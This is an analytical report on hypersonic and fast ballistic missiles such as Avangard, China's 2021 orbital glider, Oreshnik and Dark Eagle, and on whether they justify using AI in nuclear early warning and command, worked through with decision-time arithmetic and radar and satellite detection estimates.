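# Hypersonic nuclear missiles and the argument for AI in nuclear command

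## Missile speed, early warning and the decision to launch

A hypersonic missile manoeuvres in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia and China have fielded them. The United States is developing its own, which as far as anyone knows will not carry nuclear warheads. Some strategists and officials argue that these missiles would leave a country's leaders too little time to confirm a nuclear attack and decide on a response, and that artificial intelligence (AI) must therefore help with warning and command.

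The nuclear command system, which specialists call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. The American system has perhaps 250 separate ground, space and airborne parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. Outside analysts have timed the American system in some detail, which provides a starting point for working out what a faster missile would change.

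### Four kinds of fast missile

A ballistic missile burns its rocket for a few minutes, then follows an arc determined almost entirely by gravity. A hypersonic glide vehicle, or glider, also starts on a rocket, but it then glides and steers through the upper atmosphere without an engine. A hypersonic cruise missile stays under power, using a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. Newspapers often also use "hypersonic" for air-launched ballistic missiles, which are carried and released by aircraft, and officials can use the term just as loosely. The Pentagon, for example, describes one Chinese bomber-launched weapon, the YJ-21, as a "hypersonic anti-ship ballistic missile".

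Speed is a poor way to distinguish hypersonic gliders from ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons points out that any warhead on a medium- or long-range rocket can pass five times the speed of sound. A glider does not travel faster than a ballistic warhead, but it can change course. Many gliders also fly a flatter, lower path, which keeps them below a ground radar's horizon for longer. American satellites would probably detect the rocket's launch as they would any other, but nobody could predict from it where the glider was going. Any warning time the defender loses is therefore lost mostly because the glider goes undetected, or its target remains unclear, for longer. For targets that only aircraft and slow cruise missiles could reach before, however, a glider does cut the time an attack takes from hours to minutes.

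Ordinary ballistic missiles can also have shorter flight times. A missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than the usual arc, reaches its target sooner but loses some range or payload. A submarine can shorten the flight by firing from closer to the target.

### An American warning event, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable for a launch decision. Its figures are the estimates of an outside expert, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command. Congress ordered an official study of the same question, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), but the public version gives no such timetable and leaves some operational details to a classified annex.

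About one minute after a Russian missile is launched, an infrared satellite detects its hot exhaust and sends the data to warning crews at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and at Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Wright, Hartung and Gronlund (2020), in *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles*, allow up to three minutes for this step.

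By minute 4 the crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes their job, based on a 2011 Strategic Command instruction. Crews must distinguish a launch from noise such as the aurora or solar glare, work out whether it threatens anyone, and notify the command centres. The instruction acknowledges that some anomalous reports will always get through. Crews are supposed to take three minutes, but they have sometimes taken longer. In a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, Blair reported that crews took eight minutes in the two scariest false alarms and lost their jobs for it.

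If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president between minutes 4 and 9 and connect whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute 9, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the possible replies and their consequences, mainly how many Russian civilians each reply would kill. Wright and colleagues say this briefing lasts no more than 60 seconds.

Radar confirmation comes between minutes 10 and 15, when ground stations in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles in mid-flight. Until then, the warning rests on satellites alone. American procedure requires "dual phenomenology", meaning that two independent sources using different physical principles must agree before the warning system treats an attack as real. On Blair's timetable, the president hears the first briefing before any radar has detected a missile, and if the radar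 report comes at minute 15, two minutes remain until the latest moment for a decision. A weapon that radars detected later would shorten or eliminate that interval.

The president deliberates between minutes 10 and 17 and decides alone. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. The president then proves his or her identity with a code, and between minutes 18 and 20 the Pentagon's war room sends an order about half the length of a tweet. Crews check it and unlock their missiles by minute 22. The silo missiles launch over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing only at minute 35 or later, after the attack has landed.

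Chambers and colleagues object to describing the decision as a fixed sequence of steps that ends in a launch. They argue that officials would move back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing replies, and that the president can always choose to wait. Most of the conferences that warning crews start never involve the president. This is a fair correction to the impression that the timetable makes a launch inevitable, but it does not give officials more time.

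Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's timetable gives seven minutes, and Wright and colleagues say ten at most. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, repeat an estimate of "at most twelve minutes". The analysts do not all make the same deductions from the time available. For instance, Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for launching silo missiles, while a War on the Rocks article allows at least five.

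### The sum

The calculation behind all these figures is a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − transmission − launch

In Blair's timetable, detecting an attack takes 1 minute and assessing it takes 3. Transmitting the president's order to the launch crews takes another 3 minutes, and launching takes 7, including the crews' checks and the five-minute salvo. These steps take 14 minutes in total, regardless of the incoming missiles' flight time.

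| Minutes | Long-range missile from Russia | Submarine missile from nearby | Ten-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Transmission | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Launch | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Decision time | 16 | 1 | −4 |

In Blair's account, the president has only seven of the sixteen minutes to deliberate. Reaching and briefing the president takes six, and the other three are a margin between the last American launch and the latest time of impact.

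With a ten-minute flight, the time left for a decision is minus 4 minutes, so even a president who decided instantly would give the order too late to get all the silo missiles out. A perfect machine that did the assessment instantly would raise that to minus 1, which is still too late. If launch took Brown and Lewis's two minutes instead of seven, the same machine would raise decision time from 1 minute to 4, though somebody would still have to get the president on the line. Whether AI helps when the flight is this short therefore depends heavily on how fast missiles leave their silos, which warning software does not affect.

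The middle column describes a problem, very short flights, that planners were worrying about half a century before anyone proposed AI as the remedy. The National Security Archive (2019) has published extracts from a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles. They suggest that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Wright and colleagues note that the American system may be too slow to launch silo missiles before a submarine attack arrives, with or without hypersonic weapons.

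### Who needs the minutes

These calculations assume that a country must launch its nuclear missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack arrives, a practice called launch on warning. The American government prefers the term "launch under attack", arguing that several independent sensors would have confirmed the warning. Wright and colleagues reject that term because nobody could know that the attack was nuclear until a weapon exploded.

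The case for launching on warning begins with silos. They cannot move and Russia knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. But according to Wright and colleagues, the United States had about 900 warheads on submarine missiles in 2020, compared with 400 on silo missiles, and eight to ten submarines were typically at sea, where they were essentially invulnerable. A state that can still retaliate after absorbing a strike gains much less from replying in the first half hour. Hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike too, according to simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited by War on the Rocks.

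Chambers and colleagues report that official policy under several administrations has been to keep the option to launch on warning but not to rely on it. They think the pressure to use it would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, and they call such an attack extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. Brown and Lewis would go further than this policy and have the president order the military to plan for retaliation over days.

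A serious objection to the submarine argument is that submarines need an order to launch, and an attack might kill the president or cut communications before one is sent. Chambers and colleagues call a strike on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time. The United States has airborne command posts and a legal line of succession to guard against this, and how much a lost minute matters depends largely on how far one trusts them. A state with a small land-based force and weaker backups has more reason to decide quickly.

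### Three kinds of software

People who propose AI for this system may mean quite different things. One is rule-based automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as taking a set action if certain sensors trip and a particular communications line goes dead. It is fast and can be inspected, but it works only in situations its designers foresaw.

Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on many labelled sensor readings until it can score a new reading as probably a missile or probably sunlight reflected off clouds. It may pick up patterns that no engineer would have written down. It is least reliable on cases unlike its training examples, and no one has a recording of a real large-scale nuclear attack to train it on.

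A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text how to produce new text. In a command post, it could serve as decision support by summarising reports or drafting options for a person who decides. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which a reader with six minutes left would struggle to recognise as false.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support. Software that combines data from several sensors would confirm threats faster and reduce false alarms, and other software would find working routes for messages during an attack. Such software could help most with the assessment and with reaching and briefing the president, which together take nine minutes on Blair's timetable. People spend part of that time talking to one another, so the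 software would save less than nine minutes. Letting software make the decision would save more time, but American policy requires a human "in the loop".

### The argument in five links

Put together, the case for AI as an answer to hypersonic missiles runs like this:

1. The missile arrives sooner than older ones, or sensors see it later.
2. Leaders therefore have less decision time.
3. People cannot assess the attack and decide properly in the time that remains.
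4. AI can give back enough of that time to matter.
5. The time is worth the new errors that AI brings.

The conclusion follows only if all five tests are met. A glider that flies no faster than a ballistic warhead may still meet the first if radars detect it late. But the lost minutes matter little to a government prepared to wait out the attack, and in that case the argument fails before AI becomes relevant. People may also cope badly for reasons unrelated to time pressure. Chambers and colleagues list groupthink, bad assumptions and information overload among the other causes of miscalculation, and more data arriving faster could make the overload worse.

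In *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, Hays (2026) presents the hopeful case that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for more people to confer for longer. This benefit would depend on the AI's output being as reliable as hurried officers assume it is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is likely to be strongest when there is no time to check.

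The American military has already had to choose between speed and accuracy in missile warning, and its choice depends on the missile. For short-range missiles in a regional war, Hayes reports, commanders want the fastest possible warning and accept more false alarms, because a false alarm only sends troops to shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the standard is close to zero error. Anyone who wants AI to speed up nuclear warning has to show that it can do so without raising the error rate to the level accepted in regional wars.

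## Intercontinental gliders: Russia's Avangard and China's 2021 orbital test

Avangard is a Russian glider with a nuclear warhead and enough range to reach the United States. It would fly between the same two countries as the ballistic missiles in Blair's timetable, so their flights can be compared minute by minute. In 2021 China tested another kind of long-range glider, which went round the world before coming down. American commanders have said such weapons threaten their ability to warn of an attack.

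### A new glider on an old rocket

The UR-100NUTTKh, a silo-based missile that NATO calls the SS-19, carries Avangard. The missile entered service in 1980 with six warheads. Russia later retired these missiles, then converted a small number of them to carry one glider each. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that two regiments at Dombarovsky, near the Kazakh border, have the converted missiles. The first regiment finished rearming in December 2021. The second reportedly finished two years later, but workers were still laying cables there in March 2026, and it may not be fully operational.

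The survey's table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, lists 12 Avangard launchers with one glider each. Russia's land-based missiles can carry an estimated 1,092 warheads, so gliders make up about one percent of them. Russia has not published the yield of Avangard's warhead, and the circulating figures of up to two megatons are guesses.

Avangard's last known flight test took place in December 2018. In early September 2026, Russia closed the airspace and warned residents along a route it had used for earlier Avangard tests, but apparently no launch followed. Russia says the glider exceeds twenty times the speed of sound. Cole (2026) points out in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* that neither that speed nor the weapon's readiness for combat has been independently confirmed.

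The Sarmat, a newer and much larger missile, will probably replace the SS-19 eventually, and a few Sarmats could carry gliders too. Its development has gone badly. In November 2025, a missile failed just after launch from a silo at Dombarovsky. *A failed test launch in Yasnyy* (2025) identifies it as most likely a Sarmat, but lists an Avangard booster among the other possibilities. A Sarmat did fly successfully in May 2026, and Cole reports that satellite pictures from that November suggest the first ones may be entering service.

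President Vladimir Putin presented Avangard in March 2018 as one of six weapons that American defences could not stop. He said they restored Russia's deterrent after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences. Putin said the glider would manoeuvre around missile defences, according to Brookings' *Putin on the nukes*, which also describes the videos that accompanied his presentation.

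The physics supports this purpose. Wright and Tracy explain in *Hypersonic Weapons* that the two long-range American interceptors find their targets with an infrared sensor that would overheat in the air below about 100 km, so they can hit only objects in space. A warhead on an efficient 10,000 km arc climbs to about 1,500 km and spends most of its flight within their reach, while a glider spends most of its flight too low for them to hit. The designers of HTV-2, an experimental American glider, planned for it to cover about three-quarters of a 7,600 km flight below 100 km, and to glide below 50 km for about 60 percent of the distance.

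Russia could already overwhelm the few American interceptors by firing more missiles than there are interceptors. Avangard makes more sense as insurance against better defences in the future. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American defences will one day threaten their ability to retaliate. The glider can serve this purpose without arriving sooner than a ballistic missile.

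### How long the flight takes

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) is the fullest public calculation of a glider's flight. Tracy and Wright tested claims that these weapons are faster than ballistic missiles and nearly invisible, and so leave a country "insufficient time" to confirm an attack. Since Avangard's characteristics are secret, they modelled HTV-2, a glider the United States flew in 2010 and 2011. They assumed it had a mass of 1,000 kg and was launched on a Minotaur IV, a three-stage rocket converted from an American intercontinental missile. For comparison, they modelled a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket.

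A glider's range depends mainly on its lift-to-drag ratio, the amount of lift it generates per unit of drag. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) estimated a ratio of 2.6 for HTV-2 from Pentagon flight data. The estimate was part of a simple model that he also used to calculate how much warning a glider attack would give. Tracy and Wright use the same ratio in a more detailed simulation and get a similar range. For a glide that starts at 6.1 km/s and a height of about 50 km, Acton's model gives 7,500 km and theirs gives 7,630 km.

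The simulated flight begins like that of any long-range missile. The rocket burns out, and the vehicle coasts above the atmosphere. It re-enters and starts to pull out of its dive at 7.1 km/s, losing 1 km/s as it levels off. The glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km/s.

From then on, drag slows it continuously. A short calculation shows by how much. In a level glide, the vehicle's speed around the curved Earth offsets part of its weight, and lift has to support the rest. Drag equals lift divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, so:

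deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the speed, r is the distance from the Earth's centre and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. At 6 km/s the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km/s it loses twice as much, because its speed now supports less of its weight and the wings must do more. The distance it covers while slowing from v₁ to v₂ is:

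distance = (L/D) × (r/2) × ln[(gr − v₂²) ÷ (gr − v₁²)]

For a fall from 6 km/s to 3 km/s this gives about 5,900 km. Tracy and Wright's simulation gives 6,000 km.

A ballistic warhead avoids nearly all this drag but takes a longer route, up through space and down again. Over about 8,000 km, roughly the distance from Russia to the United States, the glider arrives slightly sooner because its route is shorter. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* gives flight times of 25 minutes for the glider and 30 for a ballistic missile on its normal arc. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives before the glider, by a margin that grows with distance.

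Critics quoted in the same article object that HTV-2 was a decade-old design that never completed a full test flight, and that newer gliders are very different. This objection is reasonable for range and manoeuvrability but matters much less for flight time. Even without drag, a glider that started at 6.1 km/s would need nearly 14 minutes to glide 5,000 km, so it would arrive about 24 minutes after launch. To arrive much sooner, it would need a higher starting speed, and a rocket that could provide it would also speed up a ballistic warhead.

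A 25-minute flight leaves 11 minutes of decision time instead of 16, by the subtraction used for the American system. If reaching and briefing the president still takes six minutes and officers keep their three-minute margin, the president has two minutes to deliberate instead of seven. That is a serious loss, but Russia does not need gliders to cause it. Ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories or missiles launched from submarines close to the coast could cut decision time further.

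### What the satellites would see

Avangard is launched on a full-sized intercontinental missile, so the satellites that give the first warning should still detect and report it about a minute after launch.

Tracy and Wright also asked whether satellites could follow the glider afterwards. Friction with the air heats the top of the glider to about 1,300 to 1,950 kelvin, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space typically stays below 300 kelvin. They calculated how much infrared light a surface that hot would give off and compared it with what two generations of American satellites can detect.

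The older generation, the Defense Support Program (DSP), dates from the 1970s. Its sensors use a narrow band of wavelengths in which the atmosphere blocks most of the glow from the ground. They routinely detected Iraqi Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, so outsiders can roughly estimate the faintest source the sensors can detect. By that estimate, a glider that started at 6 km/s would be bright enough to detect for the first 19 minutes of its glide. On a 25-minute flight the glide lasts only about 15 minutes, so in principle DSP could detect the glider throughout.

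The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose first satellite was launched in 2011, should do better still. Tracy and Wright find that it could detect a glider for almost its entire glide, even on the longest flights. Once the glider became too faint to see, it could fly only about 400 km farther or turn about 200 km to the side. The area where it might land would be about the size of Pennsylvania.

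The SBIRS result is the weaker of the two because the satellite's real sensitivity is secret. The calculation instead uses a hypothetical sensor from a 2004 American Physical Society study, which based it on the commercial technology of the time. Both results also assume a satellite directly overhead. A missile from Russia to the United States flies over the Arctic, which satellites above the equator see at a steep slant, and Tracy conceded to Breaking Defense that DSP might lose track of a glider near the poles. There is probably another gap in tracking earlier in the flight, during the several minutes between burnout and re-entry when the vehicle has no exhaust and its skin has not yet heated up.

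### What the radars would see

Ground radar is where a glider gains most. A radar cannot see through the Earth, so how far away it can detect an object depends on the object's height. At the moment the object clears the horizon, the line of sight just touches the ground at the radar. That line forms a right-angled triangle with the Earth's centre, and the angle at the centre has a cosine of R/(R+h), where R is the Earth's radius and h is the object's height. The distance along the ground is therefore:

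radar range = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

Seen from the ground, a glider at an altitude of 50 km comes into view about 800 km away, and a warhead at 1,200 km about 3,600 km away, taking Earth's radius as 6,371 km.

A radar at the target could first see a ballistic warhead on an 8,100 km flight soon after the warhead passes its highest point, about 4,050 km away. The warhead would then have 12 or 13 of its 30 minutes left to fly. A glider covering the same distance has slowed to about 4 km/s by the end of its glide, so it covers the 800 km from the radar's horizon to the target in a little over three minutes. It has also sunk to an altitude of about 40 km, which brings the horizon closer, so three minutes is a fair estimate.

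The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a similar comparison for shorter-range missiles by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For missiles with a range of 3,000 km, RAND calculated that a ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about 6 minutes before.

| Weapon | Radar warning before impact |
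|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead, 8,100 km | 12–13 minutes |
| Glider, 8,100 km | 3 minutes |
| Ballistic warhead, 3,000 km (RAND) | 12 minutes |
| Glider, 3,000 km (RAND) | 6 minutes |

The two ballistic figures are almost equal by coincidence. A 3,000 km missile flies lower and slower than an intercontinental one, peaking at about 650 km, but its flight lasts only about 15 minutes, and a radar at the target can track it for most of that time. The glider figures differ because of speed. The radar can't detect either glider until it is within 700 or 800 km. To take six minutes to cover that distance, RAND's glider must average only about 2 km/s. The intercontinental glider is still going twice as fast, so it gives less radar warning despite its longer range.

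The American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain are thousands of kilometres forward of the target, which is why Blair could put radar confirmation between minutes 10 and 15 of a 30-minute flight. A glider that passed directly over one of these stations halfway through its flight would come into view at about minute 10 or 11, roughly when a ballistic warhead would. But it would have to pass close to a station to be detected that early. The Alaska and Greenland stations are about 3,000 km apart, so their coverage overlaps generously if each can detect a ballistic warhead 3,600 km away. If each can detect a glider only 800 km away, there is a gap of about 1,400 km between them.

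If a glider flew through that gap and radar next detected it near the target, confirmation would come at about minute 22. To launch all the silo missiles before a 25-minute flight ended, the president would have to decide by minute 15, or by minute 12 with Blair's margin. The first warning would still come, but radar confirmation could arrive seven to ten minutes too late to use.

Continued tracking by satellite would help, but a second infrared satellite could not supply the dual phenomenology that American procedure requires, meaning confirmation by two different kinds of sensor. A president facing such a glider would have to act on infrared evidence alone or wait. Software could not help radar detect the glider earlier, though it might extract more information from the satellite data. Officials would then have to decide whether that could count as confirmation.

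### The Pentagon's reply

Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an arms-control group whose *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) later urged the United States to slow its own hypersonic programmes. Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonics research, had already responded to the modelling study in the Breaking Defense article. By the reporter's account, White accepted the arithmetic on intercontinental flight times but called it beside the point. He said no country is developing these weapons to arrive five or ten minutes sooner.

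That is an important concession from a senior official with every reason to stress the threat. White's own case is based on manoeuvre. A glider can set off in one direction and turn towards another, and it might fly around a radar's field of view. White argued that even if satellites detect it, working out "what targets are at risk" becomes far more complicated. White also distinguished detection from tracking. An interceptor needs a glider's exact position at every moment, which a satellite that only registers a hot object cannot provide.

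Tracy answered that a country does not need such precision just to know that an attack is coming. This seems right, since a president deciding whether to retaliate does not need the data that would guide an interceptor into the glider. But White's argument about targets is harder to dismiss, because the president does need to know whether the weapon is heading for missile silos, a bomber base or Washington. Officers could tell a president this within minutes of a ballistic launch. With a glider, they might have to give a list of possible targets and shorten it as the glider flew.

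The list would shrink, though, because turning reduces a glider's speed and range. To turn, a glider rolls to one side and uses part of its lift to push it sideways. That leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks into thicker air and slows down. Wright and Tracy's later paper finds that these losses can be large when a glider manoeuvres in mid-flight. A glider that took a long detour around the radars would arrive later and might not reach the most distant targets.

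The size of the force matters at least as much as any of this. Twelve gliders could not destroy 400 silo missiles. That would also take hundreds of ballistic warheads, which radars would detect as usual. The loss of radar confirmation matters most in a small attack by gliders alone, aimed at leaders, command posts or the warning radars themselves, perhaps as the first stage of a larger attack. Avangard makes a strike on the national leadership, the case that most worries Chambers and colleagues, somewhat more dangerous. But nearly all the silos, and the submarines, would survive a dozen incoming warheads, so launching the silo missiles within minutes would be a strange response.

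White also said that the American programmes were all meant for regional wars, where a glider can reach its target in 10 or 20 minutes, compared with two hours or more for a bomber or cruise missile. Many general claims that hypersonic missiles leave less time are true of such wars but misleading when applied to a nuclear attack on the United States, which intercontinental missiles have been able to reach in about half an hour since they first entered service.

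### China's test of July 2021

On 27 July 2021 China launched a rocket that carried a glider around the world and released it to come down in China. The Financial Times revealed the test that October, citing people familiar with American intelligence. It reported that the rocket was a Long March, a type China uses to launch satellites, and that the glider missed its target by about two dozen miles. The newspaper noted that the rocket's makers had announced the 77th and 79th flights of the Long March 2C that summer but not the 78th. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power said the flight covered about 40,000 km and lasted more than 100 minutes.

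Specialists call this method fractional orbital bombardment. A ballistic warhead falls back to Earth because it never reaches orbital speed, about 7.8 km/s. A fractional orbital weapon reaches that speed and would stay in orbit, but a braking rocket brings it down before it completes a lap. The Soviet Union kept 18 such missiles in silos from around 1969 until 1983. Their warheads fell once they left orbit, whereas the Chinese vehicle could glide and steer.

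An orbital weapon can approach from any direction. The big northern radars cover the shortest route from China to the United States, which is about 11,000 km over the Arctic. The opposite route, over the Antarctic, is about 29,000 km. At the average speed of the 2021 test, roughly 400 km a minute, the weapon would take more than 70 minutes to fly this route, about twice as long as a ballistic missile would need to fly over the north.

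American radar cover is thinnest to the south. Besides the northern stations, radars in California and Massachusetts watch the oceans for submarine-launched missiles. In the 1990s the Air Force closed two radars, in Georgia and Texas, that had covered the southern approaches. A large radar at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida faces south, but it mainly tracks satellites. Even a well-placed radar would detect an object orbiting at 150 km only when it came over the horizon about 1,400 km away, three minutes before it passed overhead.

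In August 2021, two months before the public learned of the test, General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, told a conference that China had recently demonstrated a very advanced glider that would seriously challenge NORAD's ability to warn of an attack and assess it. In September, Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force, explained that an orbital weapon need not follow the usual path of an intercontinental missile and could therefore avoid defences and warning systems. After the story broke, General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called the test very close to a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. General John Hyten, Milley's deputy, told CBS News that the glider had come close enough to its target.

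Of VanHerck's two tasks, warning and assessment, assessment would suffer more. Infrared satellites would detect a Long March launch as easily as that of any other large rocket, and because the flight takes over an hour, the time between launch and impact would increase. But officers would lack a reason to treat the launch as an attack, because China launches satellites dozens of times a year and an orbital weapon behaves like a satellite for much of its flight. If they recognised it as a weapon only when it braked to leave orbit, or when a southern radar picked it up, most of that hour would already have passed. Better satellites and tracking software could help them follow the object, but they could not tell from its path alone what it carried or whether China meant to bring it down.

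China denied that it had tested a weapon. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said it had been a routine test of a reusable spacecraft, meant to make space travel cheaper. This could be true, since a spaceplane also re-enters at high speed and glides. But American officials describe a vehicle that came down on or near a target, and a spacecraft meant for reuse would not be recovered that way. China's silence about the launch also weakens its account. Neither government has published tracking data that would let outsiders check.

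One test flight does not give China an operational force. An orbital weapon carries less than a ballistic missile on the same rocket, because reaching orbit takes more energy and the braking rocket adds weight. It also tends to be less accurate. The US Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless forecast in May 2025 that China could have as many as 60 fractional orbital missiles by 2035. Like Avangard, they would be too few to disarm the United States but enough to threaten its leaders and command posts from a direction in which it has little radar coverage.

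## Regional missiles: Oreshnik, Kinzhal, Zircon and Dark Eagle

The claim that hypersonic missiles leave a defender less time is most plausible in regional wars, where distances are short and they often replace slow cruise missiles. *Hypersonic Weapons: Tactical Uses and Strategic Goals* (Cummings, 2019) compares two Russian missiles flying the 1,900 km from the Gulf of Finland to Sofia, Bulgaria. The subsonic Kalibr cruise missile would take about two hours, while a Kinzhal flying at ten times the speed of sound would take 11 minutes.

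That is a large loss of warning time, but an ordinary ballistic missile would also cover the distance in about 11 minutes, and the Soviet Union had missiles that could do so by about 1960. The loss due to hypersonic flight itself is the difference in warning time between a hypersonic missile and a ballistic missile on the same route.

### Two hypersonic missiles and two ballistic ones

| Missile | Type | Range | Warhead | Deployment | Combat use |
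|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreshnik (Russia) | Ballistic, ground-launched | 3,000–5,500 km | Nuclear or conventional | Russia; Belarus since December 2025 | Three confirmed strikes on Ukraine |
| Kinzhal (Russia) | Ballistic, air-launched | About 2,000 km claimed | Nuclear or conventional | MiG-31K aircraft | Ukraine, since 2022 |
| Zircon (Russia) | Scramjet cruise missile | About 1,000 km | Nuclear or conventional | Warships | Ukraine |
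| Dark Eagle (US) | Glider, ground-launched | 2,700–3,500 km | Conventional only | First battery, in Washington State | None reported |

Only Zircon and Dark Eagle are hypersonic in the strict sense. Kinzhal is a borderline case because it is an air-launched ballistic missile that can manoeuvre somewhat. The range Russia claims for it probably includes part of the aircraft's flight.

Oreshnik is clearly a ballistic missile. In *The Oreshnik IRBM*, a podcast published the day after the missile was first used, Lewis and Stein (2024) take it to be the RS-26 or a close relative. Russia tested the RS-26 more than a decade ago, and Lewis describes it as an intercontinental missile with its third stage removed. According to *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia*, an online compilation, Oreshnik's warheads come down at more than ten times the speed of sound. The warheads of any ballistic missile with a similar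 range also come down that fast.

*Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists 12 Oreshnik launchers, with six 250-kiloton warheads for each. Russia may have very few missiles for them. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) cites a report by Dallas Analytics, a private Ukrainian firm, that Russia ordered four more Oreshniks after the first strike and had one left by June 2026. The figure comes from a single source, reportedly inside the Russian defence ministry, and Russia will probably build more. If the figure is even roughly right, Russia can use Oreshnik to frighten Europe but has too few to disarm any country.

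Dark Eagle reached the US Army about three years late. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programmes, said it was "fully fielded" in an interview reported in Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* on 30 November 2026. Eight months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported that, according to recent Pentagon assessments, the missile needed more testing before it was deployed. A Dark Eagle battery has four launchers with two missiles each, according to Army Recognition (2026).

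### From Belarus to Berlin

Berlin is about 1,200 km from eastern Belarus, where Russia is thought to keep its Oreshniks. For a ballistic missile on its most efficient arc over a distance d, a good first estimate is:

flight time ≈ √(2d ÷ g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,200 km, the formula gives a little over eight minutes. The Earth's curvature and the weaker gravity higher up raise that to nearly nine. Because flight time grows with the square root of distance, a route a quarter as long still takes about half as long to fly.

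A missile flying level from Belarus at ten times the speed of sound, the speed Cummings assumes for Kinzhal, would arrive in about seven minutes. No real missile would hold that speed from launch to impact, so hypersonic flight would save at most about two minutes on this route. At its reported Mach 9, Zircon would cover its full 1,000 km range in about six minutes, compared with eight for a ballistic missile.

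Oreshnik can also arrive later than an ordinary missile. Ukrainian military intelligence timed the first one fired at Ukraine at 15 minutes from launch to impact, over about 800 km. An efficient arc would have taken about seven minutes. The missile has far more power than such a short flight needs, and Russia evidently sent it on a very steep path. It could use the same power to fly low and arrive sooner.

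With the American deductions used earlier, the decision time is minus 5 minutes for a nine-minute flight and minus 7 for a seven-minute flight. Even instant assessment by software would not leave time to decide, as with the ten-minute flight in the American example. But those deductions include seven minutes for getting missiles out of silos, and no European member of NATO has missile silos. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, as are most of France's, and Germany has none of its own.

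Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, argue that hypersonic weapons are a particular problem in Europe because Russian bases are so close. They worry that a leader with a small, vulnerable arsenal might feel forced to use it before it is destroyed, but they think NATO's collective decision-making makes early use of its nuclear-armed aircraft highly unlikely. They suggest a force that can survive the first strike, so that leaders can find out whether it was nuclear before they respond. Such a force would make the lost warning time matter much less without requiring AI.

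European governments would still want the minutes of warning for other purposes, such as moving leaders to shelter or firing interceptors. Cummings expects short warning times to encourage automated interceptors, perhaps ones that fire without human approval. Automation is easier to justify for interceptors than for nuclear command, because a false alarm would usually waste an interceptor rather than start a nuclear war.

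### From Germany to Moscow

In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American missiles, including Dark Eagle once it was ready, would begin rotating through Germany in 2026. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reports that the missiles were to join an American task force already there. The task force's headquarters in Wiesbaden is about 2,050 km from Moscow.

Dark Eagle can reach Mach 17, according to El Español's *EEUU anuncia el despliegue de la primera batería de misiles hipersónicos* (2026). That is about 5 km/s. If it began its glide at that speed and had the lift-to-drag ratio assumed for HTV-2, it would slow to about 3.8 km/s by the time it reached Moscow, based on the glide equation used for Avangard. The flight would take about ten minutes, allowing for the slower initial climb and the speed lost in levelling off. A ballistic missile would take 12 minutes on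 its usual arc, or about eight on a depressed trajectory with the same top speed.

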